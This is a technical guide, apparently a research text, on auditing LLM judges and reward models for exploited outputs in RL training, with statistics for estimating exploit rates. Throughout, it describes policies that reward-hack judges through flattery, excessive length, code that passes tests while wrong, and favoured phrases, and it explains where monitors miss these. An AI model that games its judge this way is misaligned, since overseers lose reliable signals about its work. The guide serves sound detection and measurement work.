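| Detector | Mean score, genuine | Mean score, exploit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, prompted to classify the text | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Trained auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

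The reward model couldn't separate the groups, partly because the test included only responses it had scored highly. The trained auditor separated them best, so the reward model's activations contain information that its score leaves out. GPT-4 was already old by 2026, so the comparison gives little idea of how well current models would do, especially with tools.

A mean score also doesn't show how many mistakes a detector makes. A mean of 0.21 for exploits could come from scores that are all near 0.21, or from an auditor that gives 79% of exploits a 0 and the other 21% a perfect 1. Beigi and colleagues report error rates separately. For flattery, the auditor misclassified 6.8% of genuine responses and 8.6% of exploits.

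At those rates, about 93% of the auditor's flags would be correct if exploits and genuine answers were equally common. If 50 of the developer's 500 top-scored answers contained an exploit, the auditor would raise about 46 correct flags and 31 false ones, so only 60% would be correct. If only five did, 12% would be correct. Among high-reward code responses in another part of the study, 303 were exploits and two were genuine, which is far too few genuine responses to show how often the auditor would wrongly flag good code.

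Other results suggest the task can be harder than the table implies. Across the three kinds of exploit, the auditor's average AUC was 0.82, meaning that a random genuine response outscored a random exploit 82% of the time. The reported error rates would require an AUC of at least 0.85 for every kind, so the figures can't all describe the same auditor on the same responses. An auditor trained on flattery worked fairly well on excessive length, and vice versa (AUC 0.75–0.77). Auditors trained on either of these and tested on code cheating, or the reverse, scored 0.55–0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

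The test's genuine responses came from the same preference data as the auditor's training examples, so the auditor may partly have learned to recognize where a response came from. That would not help in a real audit, where all the outputs come from one policy. The result may also depend on the Hacker having been trained to cheat. A similar detector had achieved an AUC of 99.3% on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but Wen and colleagues found that a version of it did little better than guessing on their RLHF-trained model.

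The method needs access to the judge's activations, so developers can't use it on judges available to them only through a company's interface. It also produces a number without quoting a passage, so it can help auditors decide which answers to read first but doesn't show them what is wrong with those answers.

### Blind spots that judges and auditors share

An audit of top-scored outputs concentrates on the judge's mistakes, so auditors are useful only if they are right where the judge was wrong, and models often are not. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied a model called Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. They took 84 of its most confident errors on human-rated material and gave the same cases to three language models. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3%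 expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive models repeated 94.8% of the errors. For a second model of Jev's type, the figure was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected.

Some of these errors are debatable. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 cases, and they had disagreed on 62 of those, so the models may have been repeating a defensible minority view. Even so, the result is evidence against the common practice of saving money by having people review only the cases where a model is unsure. The models repeated one another's errors most often where Jev was most confident, and that kind of review would skip those cases.

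Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. Using the same design effect as for several answers to one prompt, the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.18, independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in over 99.9% of such cases. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on the other two.

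Kohli's judges included some older models, such as GPT-4o, and the main task was very different from open-ended auditing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem with newer models that chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

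If two models are each wrong on 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is also wrong on about 60% of the cases the first gets wrong. If a developer used the first as the judge and the second as the auditor, the auditor could have a measured accuracy of 92% and still miss most of the judge's mistakes.

Teams often, and sensibly, choose an auditor from a different company than the judge. However, Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated about as strongly among frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between frontier models and small open-weight models was only 0.07. By the same calculation, a small model that is wrong on 34% of all cases would be wrong on only about 45% of the cases the frontier judge got wrong. It would catch more of the judge's mistakes than the second frontier model, but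 would also raise many more false alarms.

Weaker models can improve a majority vote too, though not always. Adding five open-weight models to six frontier models raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. On the first dataset, however, a vote among just the three frontier models from different companies was more accurate, at 93.3%. An audit can use an adjudicator instead of a vote, keeping the occasional correct finding from a weak model and rejecting the rest.

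The judges in these studies worked from the text they were given, so an auditor that opens a cited trial and finds that it studied a different drug has information the judge lacked. Checking sources this way probably makes an auditor more independent of the judge than using another company's model does, although these studies didn't test that.

### Dividing the work between people and models

Models are much cheaper per answer than human auditors. At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch report, one verdict on one criterion cost about 0.04 to 0.4 cents. With ten criteria per answer, a basic check of all 400 answers would cost at most about $16. A model auditor that searches the web and opens documents costs more. If it costs $1 to check an answer once, checking all 400 answers three times costs $1,200. Doctors who charge $120 an hour and take 30 minutes per answer would cost $24,000, not counting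 any second readings.

The two also suit different faults. The table gives a reasonable starting point for the developer's audit, which a pilot may change.

| Fault | Who searches first | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual or logical error | Model with search and a calculator | Doctor |
| Unsupported claim or citation | Model that opens every source | Research assistant, or a doctor if the source is technical |
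| Easier task than the one set | Doctor who reads the question first | Second doctor |
| Rubric met in letter only | Doctor who hasn't yet seen the rubric | Second doctor, with the rubric |
| Suspected judge-targeted trick | Model that compares many answers | Person who runs the re-scoring |

A mixed team can have models read everything and send doctors only part of it. Suppose the models flag 100 of the 400 answers. If a doctor needs 12 minutes to check the flags on each, checking them all takes 20 hours. The doctors then spend another 30 hours giving a full 30-minute reading to 60 answers drawn at random from the 300 that the models cleared. The doctors cost $6,000 and the models $1,200, which together is less than a third of the cost of having doctors read everything.

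The doctors' review of 60 of the 300 cleared answers is the only check on faults that all the models miss, though a team short of money will want to drop it. Each answer in the sample represents five, so if the doctors find faults in six, about 30 of the 300 probably contain faults. A team that had checked only the flagged answers would have reported none of these.

The savings depend on doctors checking the flags properly. A model's explanation of a fault can be fluent but wrong, just like the answer it criticizes. Doctors should therefore look at the quoted passage and the source and reach their own view before reading the model's argument. They should also record any other faults they notice in a flagged answer, because a model that found a bad citation may have missed a dangerous dose in the next paragraph.

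## Measuring how many faults the auditors miss

Even careful auditors overlook some faults, so the number they confirm in the developer's 400 medical answers is a minimum. To estimate how many they missed, the team needs the auditors' recall, which is the share of faults they catch. The team can estimate recall by planting flaws and counting how many the auditors catch, comparing two independent audits, or re-auditing a few answers much more thoroughly.

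### Planting flaws

The team knows where it planted each flaw, so it can check whether the auditors found it. In the running example, the procedure is:

1. Choose high-scoring answers that are not among the 400. Doctors check them thoroughly and discard any with faults.
2. Plant one flaw in each of about 70 answers, such as an invented trial or a false claim of expert review. Make small, harmless edits to another 100, so that signs of editing don't give the flawed answers away.
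3. Have a second doctor confirm that each flaw is real and that an auditor could detect it with the time and tools available.
4. Have the judge score each answer with and without the flaw. The developer wants an exploit rate, so keep 50 flaws that raise the score and leave the answer above the cutoff.
5. Mix these 150 answers with the other 400 and give them all to the auditors, without saying which are which.
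6. Count a flaw as found only if an auditor quotes the right passage and gives a correct reason.

The developer's auditors find 30 of the 50 planted flaws. Their estimated recall is therefore 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. With 200 planted flaws and the same recall, the interval would be about 53% to 67%.

The auditors also flag 3 of the 100 clean answers, a false-alarm rate of 3% with an interval of about 1% to 8%. If 180 of the 200 answers sampled from the top slice are sound, the auditors would wrongly flag about five of them at a 3% rate and about 14 at an 8% rate. An adjudicator should check the three flags before counting them as false alarms, because the auditors may have found a real fault that the doctors missed in step 1.

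Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, since an auditor who flags every answer has a recall of 100%. Recall also depends on whether the team counts individual exploits or answers that contain at least one. An auditor who finds 60% of individual exploits has an 84% chance of catching at least one of two in the same answer, if the chances are independent. Planting one flaw per answer therefore understates recall for answers that contain several.

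To estimate a fault rate, the team would change step 4 to keep any flaw that leaves the answer above the cutoff, whether or not it raises the score. In either case, someone has to remove the planted answers before the developer trains on anything.

### Comparing two independent audits

A team can also estimate recall from real faults, by having two groups of auditors read the same answers. The method comes from a 1975 note on proofreading by the mathematician George Pólya. Klazar (2026), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the argument. Suppose a text contains e errors, and two proofreaders independently find shares p and q of them. One finds about a = pe errors, the other finds about b = qe, and about c = pqe errors are on both lists. Then

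ab / c ≈ (pe × qe) / (pqe) = e.

Suppose two groups audit the same batch of medical answers. An adjudicator confirms 24 faults from the first group and 20 from the second, with 12 found by both. The estimated total is 24 × 20 / 12 = 40. Together the groups found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different faults, or 80% of the estimated total. The overlap also gives each group's recall. The first group found 12 of the second group's 20 faults (60%), and the second found 12 of the first group's 24 (50%).

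Klazar proves that the estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, provided that both proofreaders detect each error independently and with a fixed probability. The proved bound is very cautious. At the recall rates above, it guarantees a 95% chance of being within 20% of the truth only if there are more than 25,000 errors. In practice, statisticians use an approximate standard error,

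√(e(1 − p)(1 − q) / (pq)),

which is about 5 faults in this example. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from the 32 faults already found to about 50, which puts the pair's recall between 64% and 100%.

Mistakes in the two lists can distort the estimate as much as chance can. If four faults on each list were false alarms, and none of them were shared, the correct estimate would be 20 × 16 / 12, or about 27 faults instead of 40. If the adjudicator failed to recognize that two of the faults were on both lists, c would fall from 12 to 10 and the estimate would rise to 48.

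The independence assumption is the biggest weakness, because auditors tend to miss the same things. Suppose the batch contains another 20 faults that neither group can detect, such as omitted warnings that only a specialist would notice. The two lists would not change, so the formula would still give a total of 40. But the groups would have found 32 of 60 faults, so their real recall would be 53% instead of 80%.

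Partial blind spots can also have this effect. If two model auditors each found 60 of 100 faults and their misses had a correlation of 0.56, as among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, they would share about 49 findings. The formula would then give a total of about 73 faults. Together the auditors would have found 71, so their recall would appear to be 97% when it was actually 71%.

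The opposite error occurs if the two audits look for different things. If one auditor checks sources and the other checks calculations, they may find almost none of the same faults, and the formula would then give a huge estimate of the number of undiscovered faults. The formula suits two complete audits with the same instructions, not the specialised passes that make a single audit more thorough.

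A team that has planted flaws can use them to test whether two groups of auditors find flaws independently. If one group finds 30 of 50 planted flaws and the other finds 25, about 15 should be found by both if the groups are independent. If both find the same 22, they tend to miss the same flaws, and the team should treat the estimate from real faults as an upper limit on recall. Pairing a doctor with a model that opens every source may help, because they are likely to miss different faults.

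### Re-auditing a few answers in depth

In a deep re-audit, specialists recheck a small random sample of answers that the auditors have already read, spending far more time on each than the auditors did. The sample must include answers that the auditors cleared. The specialists open every source and redo every calculation without seeing the original findings. An adjudicator then combines the two sets of findings into one list of confirmed faults.

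Suppose the specialists re-audit 40 of the 200 answers from the top slice, and the final list includes faults in 12 of them, seven of which the original auditors had correctly flagged. The original auditors' recall is then about 58%, with an interval of 32% to 81%. At three hours per answer and $120 an hour, the re-audit costs $14,400. Finding 50 faulty answers, to match the number of planted flaws, would require re-auditing about 167 answers at a cost of about $60,000.

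This is the only one of the three methods that searches directly for real faults that the original auditors missed. But specialists can miss faults too, so the method gives an upper limit on the auditors' recall unless the specialists find every fault. If three more of the 40 answers contain a fault that nobody found, the original auditors caught seven of 15 faulty answers, and their recall was 47%.

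*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used a method that takes less work than planting errors. It compared human reviewers with five automated reviewing systems on 600 papers submitted to AI conferences. A language model checked the criticisms in the human and automated reviews against each paper, and the ones it accepted became the reference list of flaws. Human reviewers had found 31% of the critical flaws on the list, a system called Reviewer2 had found 64%, and the other four systems had found between 20% and 35%.

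The reference list includes only flaws that at least one reviewer mentioned, so all these figures are probably too high. The list also depends on the checking model's judgments of which criticisms were valid, and these matched senior researchers' judgments 78% of the time. The comparison is reasonable evidence that Reviewer2 finds more flaws than a typical human reviewer, but it doesn't show what share of all flaws either one finds.

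### How many planted errors people find

Medical journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. A group that didn't know it was taking part in a study did no differently either.

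Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2008, with nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, they sent the papers to over 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, and between 418 and 522 reviewed each one. On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%. These rates may overstate how well reviewers detect errors, because the researchers had first tested the errors on three editors and two epidemiology students and removed any that none of the five noticed.

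Individual reviewers also vary widely. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes that in several experiments of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none. An audit team should therefore measure its own auditors' recall, giving each auditor enough planted flaws to show whether anyone is doing much worse than the rest.

### How many planted errors models find

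Experiments with language models have found recall ranging from 12% to 96%. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review*, Alharbi (2026) had two open-weight models review conference papers with planted contradictions, such as a figure in the abstract that disagreed with the results. A careful reader could detect each error from evidence elsewhere in the paper. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model to log claims and open questions as it read a paper, and tested it on papers with one logical error each.

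*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to alter papers so that a key claim no longer held, then had other models list the passages most likely to contain the error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared complete reviewing systems on papers with planted errors, drawn from eight fields ranging from economics to genomics.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight statistical models to predict outcomes after a stroke, then made three copies of each and planted a different flaw in each copy. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a risk factor, and the third contained an implausible jump in risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using a tool that returned the model's predictions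 for any patient Astra described.

| Study | Material | Auditor | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | 145 errors in 55 papers | Two older open-weight models | 12.1% |
| Alharbi | The same errors | The same models, with an instruction to cross-check | 22.2% |
| Fang and colleagues | 115 papers, one error each | Trained review agent with 8 billion parameters | 27% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 altered papers | GPT-5, allowed ten guesses | 39.1% |
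| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers in eight fields | One review system with six different models | 33.0% to 71.6% |
| Liu and Yang | 24 flawed prediction models | GPT-6 Astra with a code tool | 96% |

Differences in model strength explain part of the spread. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same open-source system, OpenAIReview, with six models. Recall was 33.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 71.6% with GPT-5.5. The review method mattered less. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors when it reviewed the whole paper in a single prompt, about 12 points less than when it used OpenAIReview to work passage by passage with a running summary.

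Alharbi's models also found nearly twice as many errors when the prompt told them to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures. Giving them the figures as well as the text lowered recall, perhaps because they had more material than they could check properly, but the experiment didn't test why.

Recall is also higher when an auditor may report more. In an experiment by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 19.2% with three guesses and 39.1% with ten. Two of the systems that Nguyen and colleagues tested report only about five to ten important comments per paper, and they found at most 27% of the planted errors. An auditor can also notice a flaw and fail to report it. Fang and colleagues found errors that their agent had written in its log but left out of the review. An audit team can recover such flaws by collecting its auditors' working notes along with their final findings.

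Some kinds of error are much harder to find than others. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small changes to equations. In Alharbi's experiment, one of the two models caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, but neither caught any reversed trends. Overall recall therefore depends heavily on the mix of planted flaws.

### Why one auditor found almost everything

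GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 models, with an interval of 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

GPT-6 Astra is much newer than the models in the other experiments, but the task also made the flaws easier to find. A reviewer of a paper has to work out from the text whether a claim is wrong, whereas GPT-6 Astra could change one detail about an imaginary patient and see how the predicted risk changed. It made a median of 12 tool calls per run. The flaws were also large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, although it didn't mention that anyone had planted any flaws. A program that Liu and Yang wrote with those three kinds in mind found all 24 flaws. The experiment doesn't show how many GPT-6 Astra would have found without being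 told what kinds to look for.

GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. Across all runs, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. If the developer counted every such report as a finding, recall would look excellent and the estimated exploit rate would be far too high.

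Severity or ranking can help separate serious findings from minor ones. The planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. But taking only the first item would not have solved the problem on clean models, where the first item passed the test in 6 of the 21 runs that listed any.

The experiments on papers provide less evidence about false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure them, because a comment on an unaltered passage might describe a genuine error in the original paper. They also ran a public version of OpenAIReview, where users disliked 283 comments, and a language model classified 39% of those as false positives. When Alharbi's models received only text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

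### When a planted error is not an error

Recall looks too low when some of the planted flaws aren't flaws. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. Counting the ambiguous ones as invalid, 17.5% of the sample was invalid. If the same share of all their planted errors was invalid and GPT-5.5 had flagged none of these, its recall on the valid ones would have been about 87% instead of 71.6%.

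Invalid planted errors can also make models appear to share a blind spot. Together, the six models missed 16.7% of the planted errors, but they would have missed less than 1% if each had missed errors independently. Similar weaknesses could explain the difference. However, a similar share of the planted errors was not clearly valid, so the models may have been right not to report many of the changes they all missed. In the running example, a second doctor therefore checks every planted flaw.

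### Planting a bias in the judge

Planting a flaw in an answer tests whether auditors can find a flaw that a person or model designed. Wang and colleagues instead planted biases in a judge and let a policy find its own way to exploit them. In their test environment, CHERRL, a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score when it detects the chosen feature, and training uses the total.

The researchers used a program with fixed patterns to search for the feature in answers with a total score of at least 0.99, and ignored any training step with fewer than 20 such answers. They dated the start of the exploit to the first step where the bonus raised the average score by a minimum amount and the feature appeared in a minimum share of top-scored answers. They tried 12 combinations of these thresholds, with minimum shares from 15% to 30%, and took the most common date as the reference.

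The table compares this reference with estimates from their auditing agent and from a general coding agent running Claude Opus.

| Planted bias and data | Reference step (range) | Auditing agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instruction following | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 |
| Favoured words, instruction following | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 |
| Format, instruction following | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 |
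| Favoured words, medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 |
| Blessing phrases, medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 |

The auditing agent was off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the format bias, which spread gradually and had no clear starting point. Its estimate was within the reference range in four of the six runs and missed by five or six steps in the other two. The general agent was off by 46 steps on average, mainly because it dated the format exploit 180 steps too early. Part of the auditing agent's advantage seems to come from its procedure, since a general coding agent running the same Qwen model was off by 33 steps on average.

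These are good results for exploits that are already common. By the reference step, the feature was in at least 15% of the top-scored answers, and the agent could compare thousands of answers from different stages of training. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent would notice an exploit in 2% of the top-scored answers. Each run also had only one planted bias.

People could also recognise the features when they knew what to look for. Five of the researchers independently labelled 120 answers as showing no sign of the feature, a weak sign or a dominant pattern. All five agreed on 85 answers, and in 34 of the other 35 their labels differed by only one step. The labels were consistent, but the researchers had a definition of the feature in front of them. Auditors without one would probably find fewer cases, especially weak ones.

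### Making planted flaws more realistic

Real exploits may be harder to find than planted flaws. Nguyen and colleagues used one language model to write the planted errors and another to filter them, and they warn that both steps may have favoured errors that models detect easily. If so, recall on these errors would be higher than on the errors that matter most to experts.

Auditors' recall on planted flaws can also overstate their recall on the flaws in top-scored answers, because those flaws have already got past the judge. Suppose half of a team's planted flaws are obvious and half are subtle. The judge marks down 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, while the auditors find 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. The auditors' recall on all the planted flaws is 60%. But 82% of the flaws that get past the judge are subtle, so recall on those flaws is only 41%.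 Scoring the flawed answers with the judge and discarding the ones it marks down, as in step 4 above, corrects for this.

Training can produce flaws that random edits rarely imitate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, training produced wrong programs that passed the evaluators' usual tests. A program with a randomly planted bug would usually have failed at least one of them.

The developer could get closer to such flaws by using questions with known answers. For instance, the policy could write 64 answers to each of several hundred medical exam questions, and the team could keep those that the judge scored above 9.0 but that were wrong according to the answer key. The judge would have selected these in much the same way as the top slice. However, exam questions have tidier answers than patients' questions, so auditors who do well on them might not do as well on patients' questions.

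Training a copy of the policy against a deliberately biased judge, as in CHERRL, would provide exploits that the policy had learned to write. The early, weak examples are useful as well as the later, dominant ones, because auditors may miss the early ones. So far, the method has mostly produced conspicuous features such as favoured phrases and self-praise. A policy that learns to leave out awkward facts would be much harder to imitate this way.

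Auditors can also reuse exploits from earlier audits by adding them to sound answers. These exploits are real, but an auditor has already found each one, so recall on them will tend to be too high. To balance them, the team should also plant some omissions. For example, deleting the ibuprofen warning from an answer about chickenpox takes seconds.

Whatever their source, the planted flaws should match the mix of real ones as closely as possible. Suppose the auditors found 30 of the developer's 50 flaws: 17 of 20 judge-targeted tricks, nine of 15 invented citations, and four of 15 answers that met the rubric in letter only. Their recall on the planted flaws would be 60%. If three-fifths of the real exploits were of the last kind and the rest were divided equally between the other two, recall on real exploits would be about 45%.

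The team doesn't know the real mix of flaws, and the auditors' own findings will underrepresent the kinds they often miss. A deep re-audit of even 40 answers gives a rough idea of what is missing. The team should report recall separately for each kind of flaw, so that it can recalculate overall recall when it learns more about the mix. It should also plant new flaws for each new version of the policy, because recall may change with the policy and auditors start to recognise old flaws.

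## From audit findings to an estimated exploit rate

The auditors flagged a suspected exploit in 30 of the 200 answers from the top slice and in 8 of the 200 from below it. These counts can't be used directly as exploit rates because the auditors missed some exploits, flagged some sound answers, and read a far larger share of the top slice than of the rest.

### What the team is estimating

The exploit rate in the top slice helps the developer decide whether to train on those 500 answers. The rate across all 10,000 answers matters more for GRPO, which learns from every answer.

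The excess over the baseline is the trained policy's exploit rate minus the original policy's, with both rates taken from comparable parts of the ranking. The developer can calculate it only after training.

A team may also want to know how much of the score comes from exploits, but this share is a poor substitute for the exploit rate. Suppose re-scoring shows that exploits add an average of 0.9 points to the answers in the top slice that contain them, and the slice averages 9.3. If 21% of its answers contain an exploit, exploits contribute about 0.19 points to that average, or 2% of it. Yet 0.9 points is enough to lift an answer from 8.4 to 9.3 and so into the slice.

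### Correcting for missed exploits and false alarms

If a share π of answers contain an exploit, and the auditors have a recall of r and a false-alarm rate of f, the flags come from two sources:

flagged rate = rπ + f(1 − π).

Solving for π gives the true rate:

π = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for evaluations that rely on model judges. The denominator, r − f, is J, the measure used earlier for judges, applied here to the auditors.

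The auditors caught 60% of the planted flaws and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean answers. They flagged 15% of the top slice, so the corrected exploit rate there is (0.15 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03), or about 21%.

| Part of the ranking | Answers | Flagged | Raw rate | Corrected rate | Estimated exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top slice | 500 | 30 of 200 | 15% | 21% | 105 |
| Below the cutoff | 9,500 | 8 of 200 | 4% | 1.8% | 167 |
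| All answers, weighted | 10,000 | | 4.55% | 2.7% | 272 |

The correction raises the estimated exploit rate for the top slice and lowers it for the slice below. With these auditors, the raw rate is too low when more than about 7% of answers contain an exploit, because misses then outnumber false alarms, and too high when exploits are rarer.

The overall exploit rate is the average of the two parts' rates, weighted by their shares of the outputs, 5% and 95%. Pooling the raw counts would give 38 of 400, or 9.5%, more than three times the weighted rate, because half of the audited answers came from the part that holds only 5% of the outputs.

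The estimate below the cutoff also assumes that auditors' recall is the same there as above it. The team planted its flaws in high-scoring answers, and auditors may find exploits more or less easily in lower-scoring ones. If recall below the cutoff were 40%, the corrected rate would be 2.7% instead of 1.8%.

The same formula gives the excess once the developer has trained the policy. If auditors with unchanged error rates flag 24% of the trained policy's top slice, the excess is (0.24 − 0.15) / 0.57, or about 16 percentage points. The false-alarm rate cancels out of the numerator, but an error in the recall estimate still affects the result.

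### How uncertain the estimates are

A different random sample of 200 answers would have produced a somewhat different count. If auditors flag a share p of n answers, the textbook 95% interval for the flagged rate is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

For the top slice, this gives 10.1% to 19.9%. The formula works badly when the rate is near zero, because the interval can extend below 0% and has no width if the count is zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids both problems by moving the centre slightly towards 50%. It gives 10.7% to 20.6% for the top slice and 2.0% to 7.7% below the cutoff.

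These intervals account only for chance in which outputs were sampled. They leave out the uncertainty in recall, which was estimated from just 50 planted flaws and has its own interval of about 46% to 72%. With everything else held fixed, the estimate for the top slice is 17% if recall is 72% and 28% if recall is 46%.

Lee and colleagues combine all the sources of uncertainty in one variance formula:

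variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

where m₀ is the number of clean answers used to measure false alarms and m₁ is the number of planted flaws. In the top slice, sampling accounts for about 62% of the variance, the false-alarm rate for 18% and recall for 21%. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples, and they cut off anything below 0% or above 100%. Their method gives an interval of about 10% to 33%.

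In their simulations, with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 human-labelled ones, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time at every rate they tried. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it, except at a few rates where misses and false alarms cancelled out.

The interval for answers below the cutoff runs from 0% to about 10%, and the interval for all 10,000 answers is about the same. The developer can be fairly confident that at least a tenth of the answers in the top slice contain an exploit, but the audit shows very little about the other 9,500, which could include no exploits or more than 900.

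Most of the uncertainty below the cutoff comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from three flags in 100 clean answers. Adding clean answers would therefore reduce that uncertainty more than adding planted flaws. According to the variance formula, the best ratio of clean answers to planted flaws is about 1.3 for the top slice and about 20 for the answers below it.

Re-scoring the flagged answers usually takes less work. If the corrected rates are right, about 25 of the 30 flags in the top slice are real exploits, but only about two of the eight below it are. If re-scoring confirms exactly those and rejects the rest, no false alarms remain, and the corrected rate is the confirmed rate divided by recall, which gives 21% for the top slice and 1.7% below it. The estimates barely change, but at a recall of 60% the interval below the cutoff narrows to about 0.5% to 6%. The team should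 put the planted flaws through the same re-scoring, because re-scoring can reject real exploits and so lower recall.

When an estimate combines several rates, a bootstrap can give an interval without a new formula. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this method throughout. In the running example, a program would separately redraw, with replacement, both samples of 200, the 50 planted flaws, and the 100 clean answers. It would do this thousands of times, recalculating the overall rate each time, and the middle 95% of the results would form the interval. A bootstrap is unreliable when counts are tiny, and if auditors found no exploits, every redrawn sample would also contain none.

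### Negative and unstable estimates

If the auditors had flagged only four of the 200 answers below the cutoff, the corrected rate would be (0.02 − 0.03) / 0.57, or about −1.8%. The estimate is negative because the auditors raised fewer flags than their false-alarm rate alone would predict, which can happen even if no one made a mistake. The team should report 0% with an upper limit but keep the negative figure for averaging with other audits, because raising every negative result to zero would make the average too high.

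A small gap between recall and the false-alarm rate is a more serious problem, because the formula divides by it. If auditors have a recall of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, each percentage point of error in the flagged rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate. Fiedler found this problem with two judges that graded Gemma 3's answers to biology questions. The gap was about 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other, and the intervals for the corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

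Correction can even increase the typical error. Fiedler cites a 2003 result by the veterinary epidemiologist Matthias Greiner that the corrected estimate sometimes has a larger mean squared error than the raw one. The running example has this problem below the cutoff. If the true rate there is 1.8%, the raw rate is typically off by about 2.6 percentage points, mostly because of false alarms. The corrected rate is typically off by about 3.8 points because the estimate of the false-alarm rate is noisy. In the top slice, correction reduces the typical error from 6.6 points to 5.6.

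The corrected rate is still better to report than the raw rate. The raw rate's error is mostly bias, which reading more answers wouldn't reduce, while the corrected rate improves as the team measures its auditors' error rates more precisely. Fiedler recommends publishing recall, the false-alarm rate and J with their intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low.

### Clustered answers and repeated audits

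The formulas above assume that the audited answers are independent. If many questions share a template, the team should multiply the sampling term in the variance by the design effect. A design effect of 1.5 would raise the standard error for the top slice from 5.6 to 6.4 points. Planted flaws can also be clustered. If one language model wrote all 50 from five ideas, they may measure recall little better than five independent flaws would.

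Running the same model auditor several times on each answer adds little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge the same items ten times each. On the main set of items, ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Treating them as ten independent judgements would typically make the standard error about 2.7 times too small. By the same calculation, even unlimited repetition would have been worth at most about three independent judgements.

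Repeated runs are also a risky substitute for planted flaws. Latent class models can estimate both the exploit rate and the auditors' error rates from patterns of agreement alone, but the usual version assumes that repeated judgements are independent once the true answer is fixed. Zhang and Martinez tested this version in 42 settings, and it underestimated the judges' total error rate in every one. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrong acceptances never contained the value calculated from human labels.

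Their own version allows for correlated judgements, and its intervals for the same rate covered the true value in 19 of 21 settings on the main set. But where J was below 0.2, its estimate of the share of correct answers was still off by 34 percentage points on average. Revealing the true labels of a tenth of the items removed most of this kind of error. The team therefore still needs to know the status of some answers.

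### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the main alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction. It uses a cheap model to label every output and people to label a random sample. The sample shows how far the model's rate is off, and the method adjusts for that:

estimate = model's rate on all outputs + (human rate − model's rate) on the sample.

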